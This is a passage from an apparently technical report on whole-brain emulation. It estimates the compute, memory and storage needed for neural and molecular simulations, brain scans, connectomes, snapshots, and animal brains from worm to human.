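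Feng and colleagues do not report a slowdown factor, and none can be calculated because they do not state how much brain time the main phase covered in its roughly 2,900 seconds of computation. The brain time cannot be inferred from the operation count either. At 24.44 petaFLOP/s, 2,900 seconds amounts to 7 × 10^19 operations. If integrate-and-fire neurons needed only the 10^16 operations per second estimated earlier, the run would have covered two hours of brain activity and been faster than real time. This is implausible because every other run in the table was at least 65 times slower than real time. The program probably does many more operations per neuron than that estimate assumes, for example to generate random background input.

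In the scaling tests, quadrupling the nodes from 4,608 to 18,432 made the whole-brain model about 3.8 times faster. Doubling them from 9,216 to 18,432 made a model half the size only about 1.5 times faster, because the computation on each node no longer took long enough to hide the communication between nodes. A whole-brain model would probably reach the same limit on a machine about twice as large.

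Feng and colleagues show the spikes of 5,638 neurons in four voxels, under normal and epileptic conditions, as evidence that the model behaves like a brain. Firing is more clustered and less steady in the epileptic network than in the normal one. They don't compare either pattern with recordings from patients, and they acknowledge a mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and functional MRI.

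### Plans for JUPITER

Golosio and colleagues hope to simulate a network the size of the human cortex on JUPITER. They expect it to have 20 billion neurons, compared with about 230 million in their largest simulation so far. They predict that it would fit based on tests in which they built parts of the network. No spikes travelled between processors in these tests, so they don't show how much slower than real time the full simulation would run.

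Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported in early 2026 that the team had shown that a network of this size could run on JUPITER. The paper supports only the weaker claim that such a network should fit on the machine. Markus Diesmann, one of its authors, expects large networks to behave qualitatively differently from small ones, which would be a reason to run them even with statistical wiring.

### What separates these runs from an emulation

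No run in the table uses a person's measured synaptic wiring, because nobody has mapped it. MRI is far too coarse to supply it, since an average cortical voxel in the Digital Brain contains about 834,000 neurons. Diffusion MRI also can't show which way signals travel along a fibre bundle. If Lu and colleagues generated their network again from a different random seed, the new network would match Feng's scans just as well but share almost none of its connections with the first. The model therefore lacks whatever his synapses store about his life, however closely its blood-oxygen signal follows his.

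The neurons are also very simple. Every run since 2005 in the table treats each neuron as a single point. The largest detailed simulation that Feng and colleagues cite, of a mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, has only 9 million neurons. Lu and colleagues say they simplified their model to balance biological precision against the available computing resources. They limited cortical neurons to 1,000 synapses, although real ones may have 10,000, because memory and network bandwidth could not support more. In their tests, ten times as many synapses required about nine times as much hardware, so increasing the full model's synapses tenfold would take about 126,000 graphics processors of the same kind.

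Neither of the two whole-brain models from 2024 and 2026 can learn. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they consider the biological evidence too weak to set its parameters across a whole brain. Fixed synaptic strengths also allow synapses to be regenerated from seeds. Lu and colleagues list the lack of learning as a limitation of their model. Large simulations can include synapses that learn, however. The average record size in Kunkel's network on K implies that about 60 percent of its synapses could do so.

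Wang and Aimone (2024) argued in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on the Digital Brain, that the largest supercomputers were roughly powerful enough to model every synapse. They reasoned that the Digital Brain run had used a tenth of an exascale machine's computing speed to simulate about a tenth of the brain's synapses. However, the run's 47.8 trillion synapses are only about 5 percent of the 10^15 they estimate for the whole brain. They also think that with learning and branched dendrites, neurons could eventually need more computation than synapses. Learning takes from seconds to months, so runs that cover a few seconds of activity can't test most of it.

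CerebroSim supports their view for a brain with 10^14 synapses, at least if the neurons are points and the synapses are fixed. LineShine probably has enough memory for synapses that learn, too. Its 22,680 nodes have 13 petabytes in total, enough for 10^14 synapses even at the 96 bytes each that NEST needed on the K computer. Records for 10^15 learning synapses would take 24 petabytes and would not fit.

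## The cost of simulating molecules inside neurons

Synapses change strength through chemical reactions in very small spaces, and none of the brain-sized simulations included those reactions. At most excitatory synapses, the receiving side is a dendritic spine, a tiny bulb on the dendrite. In *A spatial model of autophosphorylation of CaMKII*, Bartol, Ordyan and colleagues (2025) simulated a spine of typical size, with a volume of 0.016 cubic micrometres (µm³). It held about 290 molecules of calmodulin, a protein that binds calcium; 60 of CaMKII, an enzyme that helps strengthen the synapse; and 12 of PP1, an enzyme that switches CaMKII off. At calcium's normal resting concentration, a spine of this size contains about one free calcium ion.

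Levels 6 to 10 of the roadmap add this chemistry in stages, from concentrations to protein states, positions and single molecules. The number of protein states alone can make a model too large. A CaMKII molecule has twelve subunits, each of which can be in 18 states. Husar, Ordyan and colleagues (2024) calculate in *MCell4 with BioNetGen* that this gives about 10^14 distinct states for the whole molecule. The roadmap allows ten per protein. No program could store a concentration for each of the 10^14 states, but a program can store the current states of the 60 molecules actually present.

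Position seems to matter less, at least for the enzyme CaMKII. When Bartol and colleagues confined half the CaMKII to a thin layer under the synapse, the fraction of all CaMKII that became active hardly changed, although the concentration of active enzyme in that layer was about five times that in the rest of the spine.

### Three ways to simulate reaction and diffusion

A reaction-diffusion simulation follows molecules as they spread by random motion and react with each other. *Modeling reaction–diffusion processes in simplified to complex astroglial branchlet geometries* (Keto, Seppälä and colleagues, 2026) compares the three main methods on the same problem: calcium binding to calmodulin in the fine branches of astrocytes, a type of glial cell.

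The first method treats each chemical as a smooth concentration c and solves an equation for it on a mesh:

∂c/∂t = D∇²c + R

D is the diffusion constant, ∇²c measures how much the concentration at a point differs from the concentration around it, and R is the net rate at which reactions produce the chemical. The number of elements is the number of mesh cells times the number of chemicals. With cubic cells of width h, a simple solver becomes unstable if the time step exceeds h²/6D. Calcium has a D of 220 µm² per second, so the 40-nanometre cells that Keto and colleagues used would need steps of about 1.2 microseconds. Halving the cell width requires eight times as many cells and four times as many steps, or 32 times the computation. Implicit solvers can take longer steps, but each step takes more computation.

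This can be used to check the roadmap's level 6, whose 10^16 compartments, spread over a brain of 1.2 litres, would each be about half a micrometre wide. At that width the limit on the time step is 0.18 milliseconds, so the roadmap's step of 0.1 milliseconds is just short enough. But each compartment would have seven times the volume of a typical spine. If the compartments were 40 nanometres wide throughout the brain, the same calculation would need about 1,900 times as many compartments and 80 times as many steps, which would raise the total from 10^25 to about 10^30 FLOP/s. Compartment size can therefore affect the compute requirement as much as the choice of level does.

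Gillespie's stochastic algorithm replaces concentrations with whole numbers of molecules in small volumes. Each possible reaction has a rate that depends on the current counts. The program adds up the rates, draws a random waiting time whose average is one divided by the total, and picks one reaction with probability proportional to its rate. It then updates the counts and repeats. Diffusion is another kind of event, in which a molecule jumps to a neighbouring volume.

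There is no fixed time step, so the amount of computation depends on the number of events, most of which are molecules jumping between compartments. In cubes of width h, a molecule with diffusion coefficient D jumps 6D/h² times a second. Keto and colleagues divided their cells into tetrahedra with about the volume of a 21-nanometre cube, small enough for a free calcium ion to jump roughly three million times a second. A calcium ion bound to calmodulin detaches at most about 4,000 times a second. Hepburn, Chen and colleagues (2012), who described a simulator of this kind in *STEPS*, therefore expected approximating diffusion to reduce computation the most.

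Particle tracking gives every molecule its own position. At each step, the program moves each molecule a random distance and checks whether it has met something it can react with. The simulation has as many elements as there are molecules, whatever the volume. The time step must be short enough that the chance of reacting in a collision stays below one. Husar and colleagues needed steps of 0.1 microseconds for the fastest reactions in one of their models. Keto and colleagues used steps of 10 microseconds, in which a calcium ion travels about 115 nanometres, roughly the width of the thinnest branches they simulated.

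### What real runs have cost

Bartol and colleagues used the particle tracker MCell4 to simulate 11 seconds of activity in a dendritic spine and a short piece of dendrite. They ran the model 50 times with different random numbers on 50 computer nodes, which took 7 to 10 days. MCell4 uses one processor core per run. If each run had its own node, the simulation ran 55,000 to 79,000 times slower than real time on one core.

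The calcium and calmodulin model of Keto and colleagues needed much less compute. Simulating one second took about ten minutes in MCell on an Apple M4 Pro, and hours in STEPS with Gillespie's algorithm. The equation solver in STEPS could not handle the finest meshes in a practical time, so leaving out randomness does not always make a simulation faster. The simulators might rank differently on another model, since this one has many freely diffusing molecules and no membrane channels.

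Simulating larger pieces of a neuron requires parallel computers. Chen, Carel and colleagues (2022) report in *STEPS 4.0* that simulating half a second of activity in one branch of a Purkinje cell, a large neuron in the cerebellum, often took weeks on one core. Parallel versions were about a thousand times faster. At that speed, a simulation that took two weeks on one core would still run more than 2,000 times slower than real time.

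| Simulated system | Method | Volume (µm³) | Simulated time | Hardware | Run time | Slowdown factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spine and piece of dendrite | particles | 0.6 | 11 seconds | probably one core per run | 7–10 days | 55,000–79,000 |
| Astrocyte branch | particles | 0.7–3.8 | 1 second | Apple M4 Pro | about 10 minutes | about 600 |
| Astrocyte branch | Gillespie | 0.7–3.8 | 1 second | Apple M4 Pro | hours | thousands |
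| Branch of a Purkinje cell | Gillespie, with voltage | not reported | 0.5 seconds | one core | weeks | millions |

Chen and colleagues also simulated a Purkinje cell's entire dendritic tree, including calcium, voltage and five types of ion channel. The mesh had 853,193 tetrahedra, and on 32 cores the model needed about 48 gigabytes of memory, or 56 kilobytes per tetrahedron. At that size, 86 billion neurons would need 4 × 10^9 terabytes, four times the roadmap's figure for level 9, although Purkinje cells are far larger than most neurons. The mesh left out the spines, which Chen and colleagues expect would increase the number of tetrahedra to 10 to 100 times as many.

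As in the network simulations, memory bandwidth limited the speed. The routines for reactions and diffusion did little arithmetic for each byte they fetched, and they approached the node's maximum bandwidth. On 16,384 cores, the voltage calculation took 76 percent of the run time, up from 10 percent on 32 cores. The voltage calculation never ran more than ten times faster than it did on 32 cores, however many cores Chen and colleagues used.

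### Whole bacteria and single atoms

Biologists have simulated entire cells, but only very small ones. The first whole-cell model, of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, took 10 hours on 128 cores to simulate one cell division, according to *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*. The real cell takes about as long to divide. The model split the cell's machinery into 28 modules and advanced them in one-second steps, so its run time is a poor guide to the compute needed to track molecules.

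Later models use JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers stripped down to 452 protein-coding genes. A 2022 model, described in *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, combined random and deterministic equations to follow the cell's metabolism and its use of genetic information. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to three dimensions and the complete cell cycle, which takes about 100 minutes from birth to division. It also combined several methods instead of simulating every process in the finest detail.

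The cell is only about 400 nanometres across, with about twice the volume of a typical dendritic spine. A human brain has the volume of roughly 4 × 10^16 such cells.

Molecular dynamics is more detailed and calculates the forces between atoms. Its time step is about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), because chemical bonds vibrate almost that fast. If the minimal cell were all water, it would contain about 3 billion atoms. At the roadmap's thousand operations per particle per step, simulating one second of the cell would take 3 × 10^27 operations, or about 55 years on El Capitan at its measured speed of 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

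Researchers reduce the computation needed by merging small groups of atoms into single beads. Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* to build a model of the whole minimal cell, as a starting point for simulating how it changes over time. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a more recent model with half the cell's diameter, and so an eighth of its volume, to make computation easier. This smaller model still contains 7,193 proteins.

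### From one spine to a human brain

The spine simulation is the best starting point for a whole-brain estimate because it includes the chemistry of learning and has a measured run time.

| Step | Value | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing time per second of brain time | 67,000 seconds on one core | middle of the 7–10 day range |
| Speed of one core | 10^10 FLOP/s | a round figure for peak speed |
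| One spine in real time | 7 × 10^14 FLOP/s | the work divides perfectly among cores |
| Number of synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | every synapse costs as much as this one |
| Whole brain in real time | 7 × 10^28 to 7 × 10^29 FLOP/s | nothing outside these pieces adds to the cost |

Even the lower total would take about 40 billion supercomputers as fast as El Capitan. That total lies between the roadmap's estimates for level 8 (10^27) and level 9 (10^30), which is reasonable for a model that tracks protein states and positions. The astrocyte runs, which tracked only calcium and calmodulin, give 2 × 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP/s by the same method when scaled up by volume. Both estimates are far below the roadmap's 10^43 for single molecules, because MCell leaves out water and takes steps at least a hundred million times longer than a femtosecond.

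The spine estimate could be too low or too high. The model includes only a few of a spine's proteins, and adding the rest might multiply the compute required by ten or a hundred. But the core probably performed far fewer operations than its peak speed allows, since simulators of this kind spend much of their time on memory access. The simulated synapse also received 50 spikes in a few seconds. Most real synapses receive spikes much less often, and a program could use a method that needs less compute for them until they became active.

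### Whether an emulation needs the molecules

The argument for simulating molecules is that learning depends on them and that even a few can make a difference. An active CaMKII subunit can add a phosphate group to its neighbour, which keeps the neighbour active after the calcium has gone. In the spine model, reducing the number of PP1 molecules from 12 to about 6 raised the number of subunits that still had this phosphate group when the second burst of stimulation began from 90 to 192. A model that gave every spine the same average chemistry would not reproduce that difference.

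The evidence is against an older and stronger hypothesis, that the tags themselves store memories. Under this hypothesis, CaMKII and PP1 form a switch that stays on for years, even as the cell replaces each molecule, so an emulation would have to copy the switch's state at every synapse. Bartol and colleagues cite a search for conditions that would produce such a switch, which found only values inconsistent with the protein concentrations measured in spines. Their own model doesn't predict one either. The tags last for minutes, or perhaps ten times longer if bound calmodulin shields them from PP1.

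CaMKII is therefore more likely to start a lasting change than to store it. A synapse's strength correlates closely with the size of the spine head, and larger heads have more of the receptors that respond to incoming signals. Head size and receptor number change more slowly, and a model can store each as one number.

If scale separation holds inside neurons, the fast molecular events average out and a program needs to update only the slow variables. Suppose each synapse needed ten such variables, each updated 100 times a second with ten operations per update. Simulating all 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would then take 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s, more than ten orders of magnitude less than tracking the particles would take.

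Random fluctuations average out less inside a single spine, though. A count of N independent molecules typically fluctuates by about √N, which is 29 percent of the count for 12 molecules but only 0.1 percent for a million. Whether these fluctuations matter depends on the reactions. In the calcium and calmodulin model, methods with and without randomness gave similar average results, which Keto and colleagues attribute to the absence of feedback that could amplify a fluctuation. They cite a model of a Purkinje cell spine in which long-term weakening of a synapse depended on chance. Husar and colleagues simulated a circuit with positive feedback that switched at random between stable states, while the deterministic equations settled into one state and stayed there.

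Random switching still doesn't require tracking every molecule. A program could switch a synapse at random, much as it could handle unreliable transmission, if the probability were known from experiments or a detailed simulation. Cases in which the molecules' location matters are harder. In a model of a biological clock, Husar and colleagues replaced the particles of one protein with a single concentration, which made the program four times faster. The results of the two versions agreed when the molecules diffused quickly, but when diffusion was slow, molecules gathered near the genes that produced them and the clock ran at a different speed in each version.

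An experiment on living spines could show what a model may leave out. Researchers would choose spines with the same size, receptor numbers and recent activity, then alter the molecular state of half of them, for example by briefly blocking CaMKII with a drug. Once the drug had cleared and the slow variables matched again, both groups would receive the same new stimulation. If their responses over the following hours and days differed no more than repeats usually do, an emulation could ignore the altered state. If they differed more, the model would need at least one more variable, which would still take far less storage and compute than a list of molecules. The experiment would have to cover many kinds of synapse, since a result from one may not hold for another.

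Some people have recovered after near-drowning in cold water temporarily stopped their brain activity. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude from such cases that a person's identity can survive the loss of ongoing electrical activity. Protein states could have survived the cold too, so this indirect evidence doesn't show that an emulation can do without them.

### Quantum proposals

A few physicists have proposed that the brain relies on quantum effects beyond those of ordinary chemistry. In one version, the computing takes place in microtubules, protein tubes that form part of a cell's skeleton. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a brain has about 10^16 of them. If each held one quantum bit and all of them acted as a single system, a classical computer would need 2^(10^16) bits to represent the system's state. That is physically impossible, though a quantum computer might be able to represent it.

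The main objection to quantum computation in the brain is decoherence, the loss of quantum behaviour through contact with the surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap cites calculations by the physicist Max Tegmark that ions and microtubules in the brain lose quantum behaviour in 10^-20 to 10^-13 seconds, about ten orders of magnitude faster than neural activity. Supporters reply that some mechanism may protect the quantum states for longer. When the roadmap appeared, no experiment had shown such a mechanism in the brain, and neuroscientists had found nothing in the brain's behaviour that classical computation could not explain.

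Another proposal is that microtubules perform classical computation, at 10^28 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom object that if each cell had so much computing power, it would be hard to explain why animals evolved large brains, which use a lot of energy.

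## Storing a brain scan and storing the model made from it

The figures so far are for the memory needed to run a model. The brain scan needed to build it would take up far more space.

Scanning and modelling a brain would produce four kinds of data. The first is raw images, the microscope's pictures of the tissue. Software then labels every voxel with the cell it belongs to and marks synapses and other structures, which produces a segmented volume. The third is the connectome, a graph of the connections between neurons. The fourth is the running model, which holds the wiring in a form the program can use, plus the numbers the program keeps updating, such as voltages and synaptic strengths.

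| Data for one human brain | Size | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw images, greyscale | 2.4 zettabytes | 10-nanometre voxels, two bytes each |
| Segmented volume, uncompressed | 9.6 zettabytes | an eight-byte label for each voxel |
| Shapes of all the neurons | 21–83 petabytes | Nowinski |
| Connectome | 0.6–20 petabytes | Nowinski's full models, with 1,000–10,000 synapses per neuron |
| Running model | about 10 petabytes | spiking neurons and 10^14 synapses |

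*Compresso* (Matejek, Haehn and colleagues, 2017) notes that the label volumes produced by segmentation are at first larger than the images they come from, because each label has to identify one cell among a great many, while a pixel only records brightness. Labels compress well, though, because neighbouring voxels usually belong to the same cell.

The estimates for the connectome vary with what each entry contains. In the simplest full model Nowinski describes, an entry takes 14 bytes and identifies the two neurons and two terminals that meet at the synapse. Adding the position and size of each terminal brings the entry to 46 bytes. He also gives condensed versions, the smallest of which takes 9 bytes per entry because it doesn't repeat the sending neuron's identifier every time.

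### The size of the raw images

A cubic centimetre contains 10^18 voxels measuring 10 nanometres on each side, so a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10^21. At two bytes each, the voxels would take up 2.4 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the digital storage available worldwide in 2025, so one scan would fill 15 percent of it.

Scans of real tissue give similar totals. *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* (Blakely and Januszewski, 2021) reports that H01, a scan of roughly one cubic millimetre of human cortex, takes up 1.4 petabytes. At that density, a whole human brain would need 1.7 zettabytes. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) reports that the MICrONS project collected 2 petabytes from 0.93 cubic millimetres of tissue, which scales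 up to 2.6 zettabytes for a whole human brain.

The roadmap's figure of about 10^21 bytes is close to what the same scan would need at one byte per voxel. Estimates for the mouse also differ because of the number of bytes used per voxel. A mouse brain of half a cubic centimetre contains 500 petavoxels (5 × 10^17), which take up an exabyte at two bytes per voxel. Schons quotes a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of 500 petabytes, which works out at one byte per voxel.

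Resolution affects the size of a scan much more than bytes per voxel does, because halving the voxel's width multiplies the data by eight. Nowinski estimates that 10-nanometre voxels are fine enough for chemical synapses, but that gap junctions would require 1-nanometre voxels because the two cells are only 2 to 4 nanometres apart. A human brain scan at that resolution would take 2,800 zettabytes, or 175 times the world's storage. Staining a protein found in gap junctions might reveal them without smaller voxels, adding only one colour channel to the data.

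### Data rates and compression

Collecting 2.4 zettabytes in a year means handling 76 terabytes, or about 600 terabits, every second. Microscopes that detect coloured labels on different proteins produce a separate image for each colour, so using 30 colours multiplies both the amount of data and the data rate by 30.

| Scan completed in one year | Size | Data rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greyscale | 2.4 zettabytes | 600 terabits per second |
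| Greyscale, compressed 128-fold | 19 exabytes | 5 terabits per second |
| 30 colours | 72 zettabytes | 18 petabits per second |
| 30 colours, compressed 128-fold | 560 exabytes | 140 terabits per second |

Zanichelli and colleagues compare these rates with the particle detectors at CERN, which produce about a petabyte of raw data per second and filter it down to 400 terabits per second. They also cite a Google data centre whose internal network carries up to 13 petabits per second. Such a network could carry the greyscale scan uncompressed, but not the 30-colour one.

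The microscopes are further from ready than the network. Each MICrONS microscope produced 3.6 terabytes a day, and at that rate a one-year human scan would need about 1.8 million microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues also mention a slower plan in which 30,000 electron microscopes would work for a decade. Spreading the scan over ten years would cut the greyscale data rate to 60 terabits per second.

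Microscope images are hard to compress because much of what they contain is random noise, which has no pattern that would allow a shorter description. Blakely and Januszewski describe a way to remove the noise before compression. Researchers imaged the same tissue quickly, with a lot of noise, and slowly, with little, then trained a neural network to predict the slow image from the fast one. Ordinary image formats could then shrink the cleaned images at least 17-fold with negligible loss of accuracy in tracing neurons.

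The 128-fold figure comes from *EM-Compressor* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2025). Its network has an encoder, which turns an image into a small grid of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the grid. In one version, each number represents an 8-by-8 square of pixels. Replacing 64 one-byte pixels with one four-bit number reduces the data 128-fold.

Li and colleagues ran a small test on ten blocks cut from H01, which together make up about four millionths of it. They used eight blocks to train and select their compressors and the other two to test them. A second network, trained on uncompressed images, found membranes and separated neurons in the rebuilt images without a significant loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues used only greyscale images and did not test whether software could still find synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they write that 128-fold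 compression doesn't compromise reconstruction, and further still when they apply that ratio to 30 colours.

*Towards 1000-fold Electron Microscopy Image Compression for Connectomics* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a synapse detector trained on H01 images compressed 512-fold scored 93.9 percent, against 94.1 percent with the originals. At that ratio, a greyscale scan of a human brain would take 4.7 exabytes. Compression degrades fine texture much sooner than it degrades synapse detection. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the rebuilt images scored 0.98 at 16-fold compression, 0.73 at 256-fold and 0.46 at 1,024-fold.

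Yang and colleagues also found that their decoder sometimes filled in membranes that were faint or broken in the original image. They consider this a benefit because it stopped software from merging neighbouring cells. It is also a risk, because the decoder fills gaps with what tissue usually looks like, and an emulation of one person depends on the places where that person's brain is unusual.

### Three scans and their connectomes

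For H01, MICrONS and the fly brain, the connectome is much smaller than the images it was made from. *Released datasets and visualizations in Neuroglancer*, the download page for H01, lists the images, the segmentation, the neuron skeletons and the database of synaptic connections as separate products. Nowinski cites nearly 27 gigabytes for H01's annotated synapses, neurons and layers, or about 180 bytes per synapse. The other two connectome sizes in the table are estimates. The MICrONS estimate is based on an assumed 14 to 180 bytes per synapse, and the fly estimate is Nowinski's own, at 8 to 40 bytes per synapse.

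| Scan | Tissue | Raw images | Synapses | Connectome | Images ÷ connectome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H01 | about 1 mm³ of human cortex | 1.4 petabytes | 150 million | 27 gigabytes | 52,000 |
| MICrONS | 0.93 mm³ of mouse cortex | 2 petabytes | 524 million | 7–94 gigabytes | 21,000–270,000 |
| Fly | whole brain, in 7,050 slices | 106 terabytes | 32 million | 0.26–1.3 gigabytes | 83,000–410,000 |

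The lists contain many errors, but correcting them would hardly change their size. In MICrONS, 96 percent of the detected synapses were real and the software found 89 percent of those present, so a correct list would be about 8 percent longer. Most of the axons are still in pieces, and Bae and colleagues report proofread axons for only 1,433 neurons. Joining the pieces would change which neuron some entries name, but it would not add entries.

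Multiplying H01's 27 gigabytes by 1.2 million gives 32 petabytes for a whole human brain, somewhat above Nowinski's range. A higher figure is expected because H01's entries also record details such as each synapse's type and cortical layer.

### What the model leaves out

A 10-petabyte model is 240,000 times smaller than the 2.4 zettabytes of images it is made from. With 10^14 synapses, the images take up 24 megabytes per synapse and the model takes up 100 bytes per synapse.

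Most of the scan data left out of the model shows cell interiors, blood vessels, glia and microscope noise. The model also omits the vesicles that hold each synapse's neurotransmitter and the mitochondria that supply its energy. If it treats neurons as points, it omits the shapes of their branches too, apart from any effect on spike delays. A model with compartments would need those shapes, so Nowinski's 21 to 83 petabytes is a better guide to the size of the anatomical data behind it.

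The model also contains numbers that the scan doesn't supply. Dead tissue has no spikes or changing voltages, and electron microscope images show little about which receptors and ion channels a cell has. Modellers would have to infer each synapse's strength from its size, and choose the other numbers from what they know about similar cells.

### Keeping the images or processing them on arrival

The main reason to keep the images is that nobody knows which details an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that early projects will have to preserve enough raw data to show vesicles and other small structures inside cells. Their storage estimate for a human connectome nevertheless ranges from 1 petabyte to 100 exabytes, depending on compression. A greyscale scan would need 24-fold compression to fit in 100 exabytes and 2.4 million-fold compression to fit in 1 petabyte, which could hold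 a bare list of connections but not images.

Software also improves, but researchers can benefit only if they still have the images. Blakely and Januszewski counted 130 million synapses in H01 in 2021, Shapson-Coe (2024) gives 150 million, and the project's website, run by Harvard and Google, gives 183 million, all for the same piece of tissue. In MICrONS, people and programs had made more than a million corrections to the traced neurons by September 2024. If the team had deleted the images after the first pass, it would have had little to check those corrections against.

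Few institutions could store all the images from a human brain scan, which is the argument for processing them as they arrive. Li and colleagues point out that imaging and segmentation usually happen in different places, months or years apart, so laboratories need petabytes of storage to hold the data in between. A greyscale scan of a human brain would produce 6.6 exabytes a day. If software could trace the neurons within a week, the project would need to store 46 exabytes of raw images at a time, instead of all 2,400.

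Tracing neurons as the images arrive is difficult because a neuron crosses thousands of slices, and software first has to align each slice with its neighbours. The MICrONS team aligned its images in two stages after the microscopes had finished, and had to match up two separately processed halves of the dataset. It took the images at 4 nanometres per pixel but aligned them at 8, which left a quarter as many pixels.

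As a compromise, Yang and colleagues propose compressing all the images 1,024-fold and keeping full detail only around structures that software has picked out. For a human brain, the compressed images would take 2.3 exabytes, and full detail for one percent of the tissue would take another 24 exabytes. This works for structures that researchers already know to look for. If some other feature turned out to matter, researchers could learn how it works from the preserved regions, but they could not recover its values for the rest of that person's brain.

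### What storage would cost

Each additional dollar in the price of a terabyte adds $2.4 billion to the cost of storing a greyscale scan. The table uses round prices typical of 2025. Tape and disk prices cover buying the media once and exclude drives, buildings, electricity and staff. Cloud prices are charged every year.

| Option | Price per terabyte | Greyscale scan, 2.4 ZB | Compressed 128-fold, 19 EB | Model, 10 PB |
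| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tape | $5 | $12 billion | $94 million | $50,000 |
| Hard disk | $15 | $36 billion | $280 million | $150,000 |
| Cloud archive, slow to retrieve | $12 a year | $29 billion a year | $225 million a year | $120,000 a year |
| Cloud, immediate access | $250 a year | $600 billion a year | $4.7 billion a year | $2.5 million a year |

The cost totals for the uncompressed scan are hypothetical, since buying 15 percent of the world's storage would raise the price. The scan would fill 133 million tape cartridges of 18 terabytes each. Zanichelli and colleagues would add two to three times that much storage for backups.

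Schons estimates, by extrapolating from the mouse, that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. Storing one uncompressed copy of the scan on tape would add roughly an eighth to that, and storing a compressed copy would add about a thousandth. But tape is slow to search, and software that traces neurons has to read the same images repeatedly, so a project would also need a lot of disk storage.

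### Snapshots of a running emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom list backup copies among the reasons individuals might want to be emulated. A backup of a running emulation is a snapshot, a copy of everything the program needs to continue from a given moment. Writing a snapshot of the 10-petabyte model at 10 terabytes per second would take 17 minutes. The program would have to pause for that time or keep copies of the old values as it changed them.

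Only a small part of a snapshot records what the brain is doing at that moment. Storing the state of each of 86 billion neurons as three four-byte numbers takes about a terabyte. Spikes still on their way to other neurons would take about 34 terabytes if each neuron has a buffer of 100 four-byte slots. Nearly everything else is wiring and synaptic strengths, which change more slowly.

Later snapshots can therefore leave out any wiring that hasn't changed. At four bytes each, the strengths of 10^14 synapses take 400 terabytes, and the same connection could write them in 40 seconds. Saving only the strengths that have changed takes less space if fewer than 40 percent have changed, because each needs about six more bytes to identify its synapse. If every spike adjusts the synapses it reaches, most synapses will have changed within seconds at a mean firing rate of 1 Hz.

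Saving a full snapshot every day for a year would take 3.7 exabytes and cost $18 million in tape. Saving one full snapshot and then only the synapse strengths each day would take about 156 petabytes and cost $780,000. These figures would be ten times as high for 10^15 synapses. If the model also tracked chemical concentrations in every compartment, each full snapshot would take an exabyte, based on the roadmap's memory figure, and cost $5 million in tape.

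A program could store even less data by recording the emulation's sensory input and random number seeds, then recomputing any later moment from an old snapshot. The recomputation takes as much computing as the original run. It also requires the machine to add numbers in exactly the same order, because a different order changes the rounding and, eventually, the spikes.

Snapshots can't replace the original scan, because they contain only the variables the modellers chose to include. If researchers later discovered that the model lacked something important, they would have to go back to the images to find it. They would then have to add it to an emulation whose synapses had been changing since the scan.

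## Computing needs of fly, mouse and monkey brains

Human brain emulation lacks both the computing power and the data it needs. Animal brains are small enough to consider these obstacles separately. The fruit fly's wiring diagram is complete, and one inexpensive chip can simulate it in real time. A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons, and its wiring is almost entirely unmapped.

For every animal, the table uses the lower, event-driven estimates that Zanichelli and colleagues give for a mouse neuron, which are 0.3 million FLOP/s for a point neuron and 4 million FLOP/s for a neuron with five compartments. Memory depends mostly on the number of synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate of 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron works out to five bytes per synapse for point neurons and ten for the five-compartment model, and the table adds 56 bytes per compartment.

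| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | FLOP/s, point neurons | FLOP/s, five compartments | Memory, point neurons | Memory, five compartments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 6,200 | 9 × 10^7 | 10^9 | 30 KB | 150 KB |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 50 million | 4 × 10^10 | 6 × 10^11 | 250 MB | 500 MB |
| Mouse | 70 million | 2 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^14 | 1 TB | 2 TB |
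| Marmoset | 640 million | 2–6 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^15 | 10–30 TB | 20–60 TB |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 10^13–10^14 | 2 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^16 | 70–700 TB | 140–1,400 TB |
| Human | 86 billion | 10^14–10^15 | 3 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^17 | 0.5–5 PB | 1–10 PB |

The monkeys' neuron counts come from 2007 work by Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues. The synapse counts are guesses. The macaque's is 14 percent of the human total, the ratio in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, and the marmoset's is based on an assumed 3,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron.

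### Scaling by synapses or by neurons

Sandberg and Bostrom scaled their human estimates to other animals by the number of synapses, and estimated that a macaque brain needs 14 percent of the human requirement and a mouse brain 0.1 percent. Schons estimates that a mouse brain made of the simplest possible neurons needs about 20 graphics processors, also 0.1 percent of his human figure.

The rule holds if the program updates every synapse at every step. At ten operations per 0.1-millisecond step, a synapse takes 10^5 FLOP/s. A Hodgkin-Huxley compartment takes 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s, as much as 12 synapses, so a neuron with five compartments needs more than 60 synapses before the synapses take most of the compute. The average worm neuron has about 20 synapses, a fly neuron 360 and a mouse neuron 3,100. Even in the mouse, compartments would take most of the compute if each neuron had more than about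 260 of them, and the roadmap's version of this level has 10,000.

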